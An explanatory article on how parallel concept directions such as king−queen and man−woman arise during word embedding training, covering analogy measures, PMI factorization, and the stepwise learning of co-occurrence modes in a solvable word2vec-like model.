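# How parallel concept directions form while word embeddings and language models are trained

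## What parallel concept structure is and how it is measured during training

A word embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word in a computer model. The numbers start out random, and training on large bodies of text adjusts them in many small steps until they help to predict which words occur near one another. In many trained embeddings, the same conceptual change moves very different words in nearly the same direction. For example, the step from *man* to *woman* nearly matches the step from *king* to *queen*, although the training procedure doesn't specify gender. A set of embeddings has *parallel concept structure* when many word pairs that differ in one concept share a direction, called a *concept direction*. Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* that language models, the networks that predict the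 next word of a text and underlie chatbots, show similar linear structure in their internal vectors.

Researchers have described parallel concept structure in finished embeddings since 2013. They have to measure it during training to learn when it forms and which concepts get their directions first.

### Four words in a plane

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the geometry. Here are four words with made-up coordinates:

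```
4 |                         • queen (5, 4)
3 |     • woman (1, 3)
2 |                         • king (5, 2)
1 |     • man (1, 1)
  +-----+----+----+----+----+-----
        1    2    3    4    5
```

Subtracting one word's vector from another's gives a *difference vector*. Woman minus man is (1 − 1, 3 − 1) = (0, 2), and queen minus king is also (0, 2), so the four words form the corners of a parallelogram. Its other two sides, king minus man and queen minus woman, are both (4, 1).

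The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals their *inner product* (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones, and −1 for opposite ones. Here it is (0·0 + 2·2) / (2·2) = 1. If queen were at (6, 4), its difference from king would be (1, 2), with a length of about 2.24, and the cosine would fall to 4 / (2 × 2.24), or about 0.89. In real embeddings, such differences are likewise only approximately parallel. No single coordinate has to represent gender, because rotating the whole plane changes the coordinates but leaves every cosine the same.

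### From a theory of the mind to word2vec

The parallelogram model of analogy comes from psychology. In *A Model for Analogical Reasoning*, Rumelhart and Abrahamson (1973) used a three-dimensional space in which Nancy Henley had placed thirty mammals according to people's ratings of how dissimilar they were. For the problem "A is to B as C is to what?", they defined the ideal answer as the point c + b − a and predicted that people would prefer the alternative closest to it. Thirty-five students each ranked four alternatives in thirty problems, and 70.9% of their first choices were the closest alternative. The model has since done less well as a general account of human analogy. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) found that a rule based on word similarity alone generally captured the full spread of people's answers better. The parallelogram later returned as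 a description of vector spaces.

In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took word vectors from a recurrent language model, a network that reads text word by word and predicts the next word. They had trained it on 320 million words of broadcast news. The difference between the vectors for *apple* and *apples* was close to the difference between those for *car* and *cars*. Vector arithmetic with their best vectors correctly answered 39.6% of 8,000 grammatical questions (such as "*good* is to *better* as *rough* is to what?"), compared with at most 16.5% for latent semantic analysis, an older technique, trained on the same text. Guessing would be right far less than 1% of the time.

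The faster word2vec algorithm made the effect famous. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) reported in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* that its vectors for Madrid minus Spain plus France give a result closer to Paris than to any other word. They also noted that vectors from strongly non-linear recurrent networks get better at such analogies as the amount of training text grows, and suggested that non-linear models also tend to learn a linear structure. They were comparing finished models trained on different amounts of text, not tracking one model during training.

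### Three measures, and how they disagree

The most direct measure is the *mean cosine*. For a concept with fifty word pairs, this is the average cosine between every two of the fifty difference vectors. Two random directions in a space of hundreds of dimensions have a cosine close to 0, so a mean of 0.3 is well above chance. But real word vectors are not spread out evenly, so a careful comparison also includes shuffling the words into false pairs and checking that the score drops.

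*Analogy accuracy* is the share of analogy questions answered correctly using difference vectors. For a question a:b::c:d, one computes b − a + c, finds the nearest vector in the vocabulary, and counts the question as solved if that vector belongs to d. The standard test set, from *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (2013), has 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic questions and accepts only the exact word, so a synonym counts as a mistake. The search conventionally excludes the three question words. In *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning*, Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas (2025) cite Tal Linzen's finding that without this exclusion the arithmetic often returns b or c.

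A *linear probe* is a classifier that uses a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) to separate two classes, such as male and female words. Probe accuracy is the share of words that fall on the correct side. It should be measured on words that were not used to fit the boundary, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a flat boundary can separate almost any small set of words under almost any labelling.

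Four small arrangements show how far the three can drift apart.

| Arrangement | man | woman | king | queen | Cosine | Where king − man + woman lands | Does a line separate male from female? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parallelogram | (1, 1) | (1, 3) | (5, 2) | (5, 4) | 1 | on queen | yes |
| Unequal lengths | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (5, 0) | (5, 4) | 1 | (5, 1), far short of queen | yes |
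| Close pairs | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 1) | 0 | (10.5, 0), beside king, with queen next | no |
| Crossed pairs | (−3, −1) | (3, 1) | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) | −0.8 | (9, 1), 12 units from queen | yes |

In the example with unequal lengths, the difference vectors are perfectly parallel, but the arithmetic fails once the vocabulary also includes *prince* at (5, 1.5). In the example with close pairs, the difference vectors are at right angles, but *man* and *woman* are so close together that subtracting one and adding the other barely moves the point away from *king*. The search excludes *king*, as is usual, and returns its neighbour *queen*, so the embedding passes the test even though it has no gender direction.

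The crossed pairs matter most for work on language models, where probes are common. Both female words lie above a horizontal line at height zero and both male words lie below it, so a probe can classify the words by gender without error. But the difference vectors, (6, 2) and (−6, 2), point in nearly opposite directions, so a probe's success doesn't show that a concept is parallel. Parallel differences don't guarantee that a probe will succeed either. If man, woman, king and queen are at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a single line, the differences are equal, but no threshold sorts the words by gender.

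Trained embeddings show such gaps too. Ri, Lee and Verma (2023), in *Contrastive Loss is All You Need to Recover Analogies as Parallel Lines*, trained 300-dimensional vectors on Wikipedia and tested them on BATS, another collection of analogies. The average alignment of the difference vectors was 0.469, which is strong for 300 dimensions, but the parallelogram arithmetic gave the right word for only 27% of the questions.

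The choice of measure matters even more when the question is one of timing, and a claim such as "the gender direction appears at step 10,000" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used. If queen moves steadily toward its ideal position during training, the cosine rises at every step, but the analogy question counts as failed until queen is closer to that position than any other candidate word. Averaging over thousands of questions smooths the jump, but accuracy can still stay near zero for a long time while the vectors turn toward one another. A probe may reach full accuracy long before the difference vectors become parallel, if they ever do.

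### What word2vec fits

Word2vec, in its usual form of skip-gram with negative sampling, goes through the text with a window of a few words on either side of a centre word. Every word has two vectors, one used when it is the centre word and one used when it is a neighbour. For each real pair of centre word and neighbour, the program draws a few more words at random. Mikolov and colleagues found 5 to 20 random words useful for small collections of text and 2 to 5 enough for large ones. The model learns to tell the real neighbour from the random words by the inner product of each word's neighbour vector with the centre word's vector, with a large value indicating a real neighbour. Training brings the vectors of real pairs into closer alignment and pushes those of random pairs apart.

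Where this tug of war settles depends on *co-occurrence statistics*, the counts of how often each pair of words appears within the same short stretch of text. Take two words that each make up one thousandth of a text. If words fell independently of one another, the two would account for one in a million of all word pairs within the window. If they in fact account for eight in a million, the ratio is 8, and its natural logarithm, about 2.1, is their *pointwise mutual information*:

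PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

A PMI of zero means that the two words ignore each other, and a negative value that they keep apart.

Word2vec is trained to distinguish real word pairs from random ones. For words i and j, real examples turn up at a rate proportional to P(i, j), and random examples at a rate proportional to k P(i) P(j), where k is the number of random draws for each real pair. The best possible classifier therefore assigns the pair log-odds of PMI(i, j) − log k of being real. Since word2vec uses the inner product of the two word vectors as its log-odds, this is also the ideal inner product. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2018) recounts Levy and Goldberg's 2014 proof that word2vec implicitly *factorizes* the table of PMI values, meaning that it approximates each entry, after subtracting log k, as the inner product of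 two word vectors.

Training cannot match the table exactly, because an exact match would take as many dimensions as the table has independent patterns, and a practical embedding has far fewer. Training instead produces a compressed version of the table, and many compressions are possible. *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) reports that the compression with the smallest total squared error gives markedly worse analogies than word2vec does. The paper also identifies which compression training selects for a simplified word2vec whose target is a closely related table, M*, of relative deviations from independence.

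The natural units of such a compression are *eigenvectors*. Multiplying a table by a list of numbers gives a new list: each entry of the new list is the inner product of one row of the table with the old list. An eigenvector is a list that comes back unchanged except for a stretch, and the factor of the stretch is its *eigenvalue*. Here is an invented table of association strengths:

| | king | queen | man | woman |
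|---|---|---|---|---|
| **king** | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.75 |
| **queen** | 0.25 | 0.75 | −0.75 | −0.25 |
| **man** | −0.25 | −0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| **woman** | −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Multiplying the table by the list (1, 1, −1, −1), which marks the royal words, doubles the list, so its eigenvalue is 2. Multiplying the table by (1, −1, 1, −1), which marks the male words, leaves that list unchanged, so its eigenvalue is 1. An eigenvector together with its eigenvalue is a *mode*. Scaling a mode's eigenvector to length 1 and multiplying it by the square root of its eigenvalue gives one coordinate of each word's embedding. With both modes, king becomes (0.71, 0.5), queen (0.71, −0.5), man (−0.71, 0.5) and woman (−0.71, −0.5). The inner products of these vectors reproduce the table, and the steps from king to queen and from man to woman are both (0, −1).

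If an embedding could represent only the stronger mode, king and queen would share one point and man and woman another, so the embedding would encode royalty but not gender. An embedding partway through training may be in a similar state, so the order in which it learns the modes affects when parallel structure can appear.

### Conditions on a finished embedding

Most explanations of word analogies start from ratios of how often words occur near each other. For example, the ratio of how often *his* occurs near *king* to how often it occurs near *queen* may equal the corresponding ratio for *man* and *woman*. Suppose the two ratios are equal for every context word, though their shared value can differ from one context word to another. The logarithm of each ratio is a difference of two PMI values, and in an exact factorization that difference is the inner product of the context word's vector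 with king minus queen. Man minus woman then has the same inner product with every context vector, so the two difference vectors are identical if the context vectors span the space. Pennington and colleagues conjectured this in 2014 in connection with GloVe, another embedding method, and Ethayarajh and colleagues proved it for an exact word2vec factorization.

In 2016, Arora and colleagues tried to derive parallel concept structure from a model of text generation in which a topic vector moves randomly through the space of word vectors, making nearby words likely. Their derivation requires the word vectors to spread evenly in all directions. Korchinski and colleagues object that this symmetry would make all the eigenvalues of the PMI table equal, whereas measured eigenvalues vary widely. The assumption is especially problematic for studying training, because if every mode had the same strength,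 there would be little reason for one concept's direction to form before another's.

Ethayarajh and colleagues do not assume that word vectors are evenly spread, and instead derive conditions on the co-occurrence counts. In an exact factorization that meets several further idealized conditions, the squared distance between two word vectors decreases linearly as PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y) increases. Word pairs with equal values of this quantity are therefore equally far apart. Four words form a parallelogram only if they lie in one plane and the values are equal along each pair of opposite sides. Ethayarajh and colleagues also state that these conditions are sufficient, but this is true only if the figure does not cross itself. If man–woman and king–queen are the diagonals of a rectangle, the four words meet every condition, but the offsets from man to woman and from king to queen are not parallel.

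Their measurements on Wikipedia moderately support the account. The quantity correlates negatively with squared distance, as the account predicts, at about −0.5. Across fourteen kinds of analogy, accuracy is lower when the quantity varies more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. Accuracy also depends on how often the paired words co-occur. It was 95.4% for common countries and their capitals, where the median pair co-occurred about 3,400 times, and 9.2% for countries and their currencies, where the median was 19. Vectors fit rare pairs poorly, so analogies can fail even when the relation satisfies the theory.

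Ri and colleagues relax the requirement from parallelograms to parallel lines. Their training objective only pulls together words that co-occur and pushes apart words that do not. When this objective is minimised, two difference vectors are parallel if the corresponding differences in neighbour frequencies are proportional across the whole vocabulary. The four words form a parallelogram if the factor of proportionality is one, and a trapezoid otherwise. Among analogies whose frequency differences were close to proportional, with a factor near one, vector arithmetic found the right word in 65% of cases, compared with 27% overall. When the differences were close to proportional but the factor was not near one, a search by direction alone succeeded in 80% of cases. Both figures come from the analogies that best fit the proportionality condition, so they confirm the mechanism but do not show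 that most analogies follow it.

These results all concern the final vectors, usually at an ideal minimum that practical training never reaches. Concept directions could reach the same end state by sharpening together or by forming one after another. Words could also separate by concept early in training, with their difference vectors aligning only late. Korchinski and colleagues raise the open question of whether some analogies are learned before others.

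### What each kind of evidence can observe

Mathematical theory gives the most complete description of how training unfolds over time. When the training equations can be solved, one can follow every mode at every moment and calculate how a change in the word counts would affect it. But the theory describes a simplified model. For example, Karkada and colleagues replace the word2vec objective with an approximation that is accurate while the inner products are small. Only an experiment can show whether the real algorithm behaves the same way.

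In controlled training runs, the experimenter chooses the text, the size of the starting weights and when to measure. This makes it possible to test what causes a concept direction to form. For example, the experimenter can remove the sentences that contain both *king* and *queen*, train again, and check whether the gender direction still forms. Such runs are practical mainly for word embeddings and small networks, often trained on artificial data.

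Public *checkpoints*, copies of a language model's weights that its developers saved partway through training, make it possible to study models of realistic size trained on realistic text. All three measures can be applied to a checkpoint's token embeddings (a token is a word or a piece of one), to its *unembeddings*, the output vectors used to score candidates for the next token, and to the vectors in the layers between. However, checkpoints don't show what happens between saves, and when a direction strengthens at the same time as some ability improves, checkpoints alone are not enough to determine whether one caused the other.

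## Theory: word2vec-like models learn co-occurrence modes one at a time

Word2vec's training equations have no known exact solution. Karkada and colleagues make two changes to the algorithm to get a closely related model whose equations can be solved exactly, so they can calculate its embeddings at every moment of training from the word counts alone. *Solvable Dynamics of Self-Supervised Word Embeddings and the Emergence of Analogical Reasoning* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the same paper, named models of this kind *quadratic word embedding models*. These models learn the modes of a co-occurrence table one at a time, from strongest to weakest, so a concept direction cannot form before the modes that make it up.

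### From the loss to a target matrix

Training adjusts the weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does its task. Write x for the inner product of the vectors of words i and j, which is word2vec's log-odds that the pair is real. A real pair then has the loss log(1 + e^(−x)), which is small when x is large, and a random pair has the loss log(1 + e^x), which is small when x is very negative. With one random word for each real neighbour, the loss over the whole text is

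L = Σ [ P(i, j) log(1 + e^(−x)) + P(i) P(j) log(1 + e^x) ]

where the sum runs over all pairs of words.

The first change replaces the logarithms with simpler curves. If the weights start out small, every inner product starts near zero, and there

log(1 + e^(−x)) ≈ log 2 − x/2 + x²/8

The same formula with +x/2 holds for random pairs. For a real pair, the approximation is close at x = 1, where it gives 0.318 and the exact value is 0.313, but poor at x = 4, where it gives 0.693 and the exact value is 0.018. The true loss of a real pair keeps falling as x grows, while the approximate loss is lowest at x = 2 and then rises. Karkada and colleagues call this the *quartic approximation* because x is a product of two weight vectors, so x² contains weights to the fourth power.

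With both approximations in place, and leaving out constants, each pair of words contributes

(P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)) x²/8 − (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) x/2

This is a parabola in x, and its lowest point is the ideal inner product for the pair:

M*(i, j) = [ P(i, j) − P(i) P(j) ] / ½ [ P(i, j) + P(i) P(j) ]

The numerator is the pair's actual rate of co-occurrence minus the rate under independence, and the denominator is the average of the two rates. The table of these values for the whole vocabulary is the *target matrix*, M*. If r is the actual rate divided by the rate under independence, then each entry of M* is 2(r − 1)/(r + 1), while PMI is log r.

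| r | PMI | M* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the words never co-occur) | −∞ | −2 |
| 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.67 |
| 1 (independence) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 1.56 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1.996 |

The second change concerns how much each pair counts. Completing the square turns a pair's contribution into

⅛ (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)) (x − M*(i, j))²

plus a constant. The factor in front of the squared error is a weight, and it varies enormously. For two words that each make up a thousandth of the text and co-occur at the chance rate, it is about two in a million. For two words that each make up a hundred-thousandth, it is ten thousand times smaller, so the loss hardly registers an error on that pair. Karkada and colleagues cancel the weight by multiplying each pair's terms in the loss by 1/(P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)). They apply the same factor to real and random examples, so M* stays as it was, and every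 pair of words now counts equally.

Now stack the embeddings into a matrix W, with one row for each word and one column for each of the d dimensions. The product WWᵀ is the table of all inner products between words, and the loss becomes

L = ⅛ ‖WWᵀ − M*‖² + constant

where ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of the squares of all entries. The program still works through real and random word pairs and never computes M*. On average, though, its steps are the same as if it were copying M* into a table that only d dimensions can produce.

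### The best embedding of a given size

A table of the form WWᵀ has at most d modes with nonzero eigenvalues. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, the closest such table to M* keeps the d strongest modes unchanged and drops the rest. The best embedding therefore has one coordinate for each of these modes, constructed as for the four-word table of *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*. Rotating this embedding leaves every inner product unchanged, so any rotation of it is equally good.

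WWᵀ has no negative eigenvalues, so the model cannot fit modes of M* whose eigenvalues are negative. For the 10,000 most frequent words of Wikipedia, Karkada and colleagues count 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues of M*. Their embeddings have 200 dimensions, so the model can fit at most 200 of these modes.

### Why factorizing PMI gives a different embedding

The best 200-dimensional compression of the PMI table does much worse on analogies than the best compression of M*, although Levy and Goldberg's result suggests PMI as the natural table to compress. The two tables are close for most pairs. Expanding the logarithm gives PMI = M* + M*³/12 + further terms, so they differ only at third order when the association is weak.

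Part of the reason is the size of the extreme entries. A least-squares compression squares every error, so it uses its few dimensions to fit the largest entries. Suppose one pair of words co-occurs a thousand times as often as chance and another one and a half times as often. The first pair's squared entry is about 290 times the second's in the PMI table, but only about 25 times in M*. Pairs that never co-occur are a worse problem for PMI, because their entries are minus infinity and one has to replace them with an arbitrary number before compressing. M* avoids this problem because all its entries lie between −2 and 2.

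Karkada and colleagues trace the difference to the order of the steps. Compressing PMI means solving the problem without a limit on dimensions and imposing the limit afterwards. This works poorly because the word2vec loss is very flat around its minimum. For the pair at a thousand times chance, the ideal inner product is 6.9, but an inner product of 4 already achieves 98% of the possible reduction in the pair's loss. Raising it further would help little, so gradient descent can use the dimensions for other pairs. A squared error measured from 6.9 doesn't account for this flatness and still penalizes the remaining gap of 2.9. Karkada and colleagues instead simplify the loss first, then solve it with the limit on dimensions in place from the start.

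An earlier comparison, *Deconstructing word embedding algorithms* (2020), reached a similar conclusion. It found that in all the algorithms it examined, including word2vec, the inner products approximate PMI and the algorithm directly or indirectly adjusts how strongly individual errors change the weights. Plain least squares on the PMI table also fits inner products to PMI, but it lacks this adjustment.

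### How each mode grows

The minimum describes the end of training. For the path that leads there, the theory uses *gradient flow*, an idealization in which the program takes infinitely small steps and each step uses the statistics of the entire text. The weights then follow

dW/dt = ½ (M* − WWᵀ) W

The bracket contains whatever the embedding has not yet learned. When WWᵀ equals M*, the bracket is zero and the weights stop moving.

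The equation is easiest to solve for an *aligned* start, in which each column of W is a small multiple of a different eigenvector of M*. Take a column s·v, where v is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ. Multiplying the column by M* stretches it by λ, and multiplying it by WWᵀ stretches it by s². No other eigenvector enters, so the column keeps its direction and only its length changes, at the rate ds/dt = ½ s (λ − s²). The square s² is the sum, over the whole vocabulary, of the words' squared coordinates along this mode. It measures how far the mode spreads the words apart and is called the mode's *variance* here. By the chain rule, it follows

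ds²/dt = s² (λ − s²)

Biologists know this as the logistic equation, which describes a population growing toward the limit that its food supply sets. While s² is tiny, the bracket is nearly λ and the variance grows exponentially. As s² approaches λ, the bracket shrinks and growth stops. The solution is an S-shaped curve:

s²(t) = λ / [ 1 + (λ/s²(0) − 1) e^(−λt) ]

The curve passes half its final height at about

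τ = (1/λ) ln( λ / s²(0) )

A mode's eigenvalue determines both its final variance and when it appears. Doubling the eigenvalue nearly halves the waiting time, because the logarithm in the formula for that time changes little.

Suppose M* has three modes with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, and each starts with a variance of 0.001. Then τ is 0.92 for the strongest, 1.70 for the middle one and 6.91 for the weakest. Their variances develop as follows:

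| Time t | λ = 10 | λ = 5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 1 | 6.9 | 0.14 | 0.003 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 4.1 | 0.007 |
| 4 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.05 |
| 7 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 0.96 |

At t = 1 the words lie nearly along a single line, with only very small coordinates in other directions. At t = 4 they spread across a plane. The weakest mode grows exponentially at its own rate from the start, but it starts so small that it contributes almost nothing until about t = 5.

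Each mode takes about 4.4/λ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final variance, regardless of its starting variance. This is 0.44 for the strongest mode in the example and 4.4 for the weakest. Reducing the starting variance by a given factor lengthens the wait before each rise by an amount proportional to 1/λ. Smaller starting weights therefore space the rises further apart without slowing any of them. With a starting variance of one millionth instead of one thousandth, the half-way times become 1.61, 3.09 and 13.8.

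In the earlier four-word table, the royalty mode has an eigenvalue of 2 and the gender mode an eigenvalue of 1. With a starting variance of 0.001, the royalty mode reaches half its height at t = 3.8 and the gender mode at t = 6.9. At t = 5, *king* is at (0.68, 0.18), *queen* at (0.68, −0.18), *man* at (−0.68, 0.18) and *woman* at (−0.68, −0.18). The royal words are almost at their final distance from the common ones, but the distance from *king* to *queen* is only 36% of its final value.

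In this example, the two gender steps are exactly parallel throughout training and only grow longer, because training begins from the aligned start and the table contains only royalty and gender. In a real vocabulary, *king* and *queen* also differ along modes unrelated to gender, which can enter earlier or later than the gender-related ones. The growth law gives the time at which each mode enters. Whether the modes add up to parallel differences depends on the table, and therefore on how people use the words.

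Saxe and colleagues also found S-shaped curves of this kind in 2014, in linear networks trained on labelled examples. Karkada and colleagues apply their approximation to SimCLR as well, which trains an image network to give similar vectors to two altered copies of the same picture. As long as the network's output is roughly linear in its weights, the loss again has the form of an unweighted factorization. This would explain why Simon and colleagues saw vision models learn in steps in 2023 when training them with SimCLR from small initial weights.

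### Why a random start behaves like an aligned one

In practice, training starts from random numbers, so each column of W is at first a mixture of all the eigenvectors of M*. Starting from the eigenvectors themselves would require finding them, which would already solve the problem.

While the weights are small, however, WWᵀ is negligible next to M*, and the training equation reduces to dW/dt ≈ ½ M* W. The component of W along each eigenvector then grows exponentially at a rate set by its eigenvalue. In the example with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, the variance along the strongest mode at t = 0.5 is about 12 times the variance along the next, although it has reached only 1.5% of its final value. The embedding turns toward the strongest eigenvector before it has grown enough to change the loss noticeably. In 2022, Atanasov and colleagues described this effect in linear networks with a single output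 and called it *silent alignment*. Smaller initial weights leave more time for alignment. If the starting variance is one millionth, the variance along the strongest mode is about 385 times the variance along the next when the strongest mode reaches the same 1.5%.

The model learns each later mode after the stronger ones have been subtracted from M*. Once the strongest mode has reached its full variance, M* − WWᵀ no longer contains it, and the strongest remaining mode is the one with eigenvalue 5. The part of the embedding that is still small has been turning toward that mode all along.

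Karkada and colleagues work this out for all d directions at once. They rotate the embedding so that its first direction carries the strongest mode, its second direction the next strongest, and so on. They track the remaining misalignment, such as the amount of the second mode that is still in the first direction. This misalignment grows until the stronger mode's variance reaches about the weaker mode's eigenvalue, then decays to zero. For eigenvalues of 10 and 5, this happens when the stronger mode reaches half its final variance. For modes with eigenvalues λ₁ > λ₂ and random starting weights of variance σ², the squared peak of the misalignment is proportional to σ² raised to the power (λ₁ − λ₂)/λ₁. As σ² goes to zero, so does the peak, and the whole training path approaches the path from an aligned start, apart from a rotation.

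The exponent also determines how small the initialization has to be. Making σ² a million times smaller makes the squared misalignment a thousand times smaller for eigenvalues of 10 and 5, where the exponent is one half, but only four times smaller for eigenvalues of 10 and 9, where it is one tenth. Modes of nearly equal strength therefore stay mixed unless the initialization is extremely small, and the embedding learns the plane that the two eigenvectors span before it separates them.

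Karkada and colleagues derive this step but do not prove it rigorously. They discarded terms that become small in the limit so that they could solve the equations, then showed that these terms remain small along the resulting solution. They conjecture that suitable bounds on the discarded terms would make the argument rigorous, and leave that to future work.

Rigorous results exist for related problems. In *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, Min and Vidal (2025) solve the same training equation exactly for general starting weights by treating it as a matrix Riccati equation, a type long solved in control engineering. They prove that the model learns the modes one at a time if the eigenvalues all differ and the starting weights are small enough, and they calculate the periods when WWᵀ stays close to the best table with one mode, then two, and so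 on.

For an aligned start, their formula applies to the example. If no mode may be off by more than 0.5 and the starting variance is 0.001, the theorem guarantees a good one-mode table only between t = 1.22 and t = 1.24, and a good two-mode table between t = 2.44 and t = 6.21. The one-mode window is narrow because the starting variance is close to 0.00125, above which the theorem guarantees no such window. With a starting variance of one millionth, the one-mode window runs from t = 1.91 to t = 2.62.

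The proof does not apply to word embeddings, because Min and Vidal assume at least as many dimensions as the table has rows. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that means 10,000 dimensions rather than 200. *Stability properties of gradient flow dynamics* (2024) proves that gradient flow reaches the optimal low-rank factorization of a symmetric table if and only if the starting weights overlap with every direction of that solution, which random weights practically always do. Neither paper proves the order of learning in a narrow model, so the evidence for that order is the derivation and experiments by Karkada and colleagues.

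### Stopping early equals choosing fewer dimensions

A two-dimensional model trained to convergence has the two strongest modes of M* at full strength. If we stop training a 200-dimensional model after its second mode levels off and before its third rises, it has the same two modes at full strength, and its other 198 directions are still close to zero. The two embeddings are identical apart from these small remainders and a rotation. In the example with eigenvalues 10, 5 and 1, t = 4 would be a good time to stop.

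Karkada and colleagues conclude that comparing fully trained models of many sizes is equivalent to following one sufficiently large model through training. For a vocabulary of 10,000 words, building M* and finding its modes takes about ten minutes on a consumer graphics card. Keeping only the first k coordinates then gives the embedding at the moment when the model has learned k modes, for any k, without a training run. If, for example, analogies about countries and capitals begin to work at 50 dimensions and analogies about verb tenses at 100, the theory implies that one large model would learn the capitals first.

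The equivalence also implies that if training stops early in this model, the embedding contains the strong modes in full and lacks the weak ones. A concept that depends on weak modes is therefore absent, rather than present but weak.

The correspondence between stopping early and choosing a dimension is exact only when there are clear gaps between successive rises. Near the bottom of a long list of eigenvalues, neighbouring values are bound to be close, so many modes rise together. For example, two modes with eigenvalues of 1.0 and 0.9 and a starting variance of 0.001 reach half their final variance at t = 6.9 and t = 7.6, but each takes more than four units of time to rise. At t = 7 the stronger mode has 52% of its final variance and the weaker has 38%. No choice of dimension reproduces that state, because a fully trained model has each mode either at full strength or not at all. Stopping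 early instead leaves modes partly learned over a range of eigenvalues. A smaller starting variance narrows this range, but only slowly, because the range depends on the logarithm of that variance.

### Where the solution stops holding

Karkada and colleagues list four assumptions: the quartic approximation, the equal weighting of word pairs, small starting weights, and gradient flow on the statistics of the whole text. They regard small weights and gradient flow as technical conveniences that further work might relax. The quartic approximation and equal weighting are real departures from word2vec, and only experiments can show how much they matter.

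The derivation depends most on weighting all word pairs equally. If the weights differ, training multiplies each entry of M* − WWᵀ by its own weight before applying the result to the embedding. This changes the table's eigenvectors, and the change varies as the errors shrink, so the modes no longer evolve independently. There is then no general formula even for the embeddings at the end of training. Finding the best low-rank table under arbitrary weights is *NP-hard*, as Gillis and Glineur proved in 2011, which means that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Gradient descent may still find good embeddings for real text, because NP-hardness only concerns the worst case.

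In an intermediate case, the weight of each pair of words is the product of one number for each word. The final embedding can then be found by multiplying the rows and columns of M* by these numbers, keeping the d strongest modes of the result, and dividing the numbers out again. This method does not give the path that training takes to the final embedding. Because the modes kept are those of the rescaled table, a different choice of weights can change which concepts fit into a small embedding.

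Two of word2vec's usual settings bring the weighting closer to equal by reducing the differences between frequent and rare words. The original program randomly skips frequent words. It keeps a word that makes up 5% of the text, as *the* roughly does in English, with a probability of only 16%, and it always keeps words rarer than about one in 400. It also draws its random words in proportion to their frequency raised to the power ¾, which favours rare words. The power of ¾ affects only the random pairs, so it lies outside the exact theory, and it shifts the target as well as the weights. The same is true of using more than one random word per real neighbour. With k random words, k P(i) P(j) replaces P(i) P(j) in the formula for M*, which lowers every entry.

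Large starting weights change the order in which modes are learned, but not the final result. Suppose the three modes in the example start with a variance of 0.5 instead of 0.001. At t = 0.3, the strongest mode then has 51% of its final variance, the middle one 33% and the weakest 57%. The weakest mode is ahead in relative terms because it started half finished. If the start is random, weights this large also leave the directions no time to align before they matter. With still larger weights, wide networks can enter the *neural tangent kernel* regime, in which training fits the data through very small changes to the weights and the model learns hardly any new features. The stepwise picture assumes small starting weights, and their size depends on the training program rather than the language.

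The theory also gives each word a single vector instead of word2vec's two. With separate matrices W and W′, the table of inner products is WW′ᵀ, whose eigenvalues can be negative, so the model could also learn modes with negative eigenvalues, which WWᵀ cannot represent. In the Wikipedia table, 5,205 of the 10,000 eigenvalues are negative, and a model with two matrices could learn the modes of any with large magnitudes early in training. Karkada and colleagues list the single matrix as a limitation of their results. Min and Vidal also prove their main theorems for a single matrix and only outline a possible extension to two.

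## Theory: which patterns of word use make the learned directions parallel

The simplified word2vec model learns strong modes before weak ones, but this order alone does not make difference vectors parallel. Each mode adds one coordinate to every word's vector, so *king* minus *queen* equals *man* minus *woman* only if every coordinate changes by the same amount from *queen* to *king* as from *woman* to *man*. An eigenvector could instead give *king* and *woman* the value 1 and *queen* and *man* the value −1. That coordinate would then increase from *queen* to *king* but decrease from *woman* to *man*. How people use words determines whether a co-occurrence table contains such modes and how strong they are.

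### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues borrow an idea from psychology, that the meaning of a word amounts to a list of features. In their model a word is a list of d attributes, each with the value +1 or −1: royal or common, male or female, plural or singular. All 2^d combinations exist as words. Each attribute influences a word's neighbours independently of the others, so the rate at which two words co-occur, relative to chance, is a product with one factor for each attribute:

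P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) = F₁ × F₂ × … × F_d

In the simplest case, the two values of an attribute are equally common. The factor is then 1 + s if the two words have the same value and 1 − s if they have different values. The strength s ranges from 0, where the attribute has no effect, to 1, where words with opposite values never co-occur.

Only the gender factor changes between *king* and *queen* or between *man* and *woman*, so the model satisfies the ratio condition that most explanations of analogies start from. Even so, many embeddings of these words would not have parallel gender steps.

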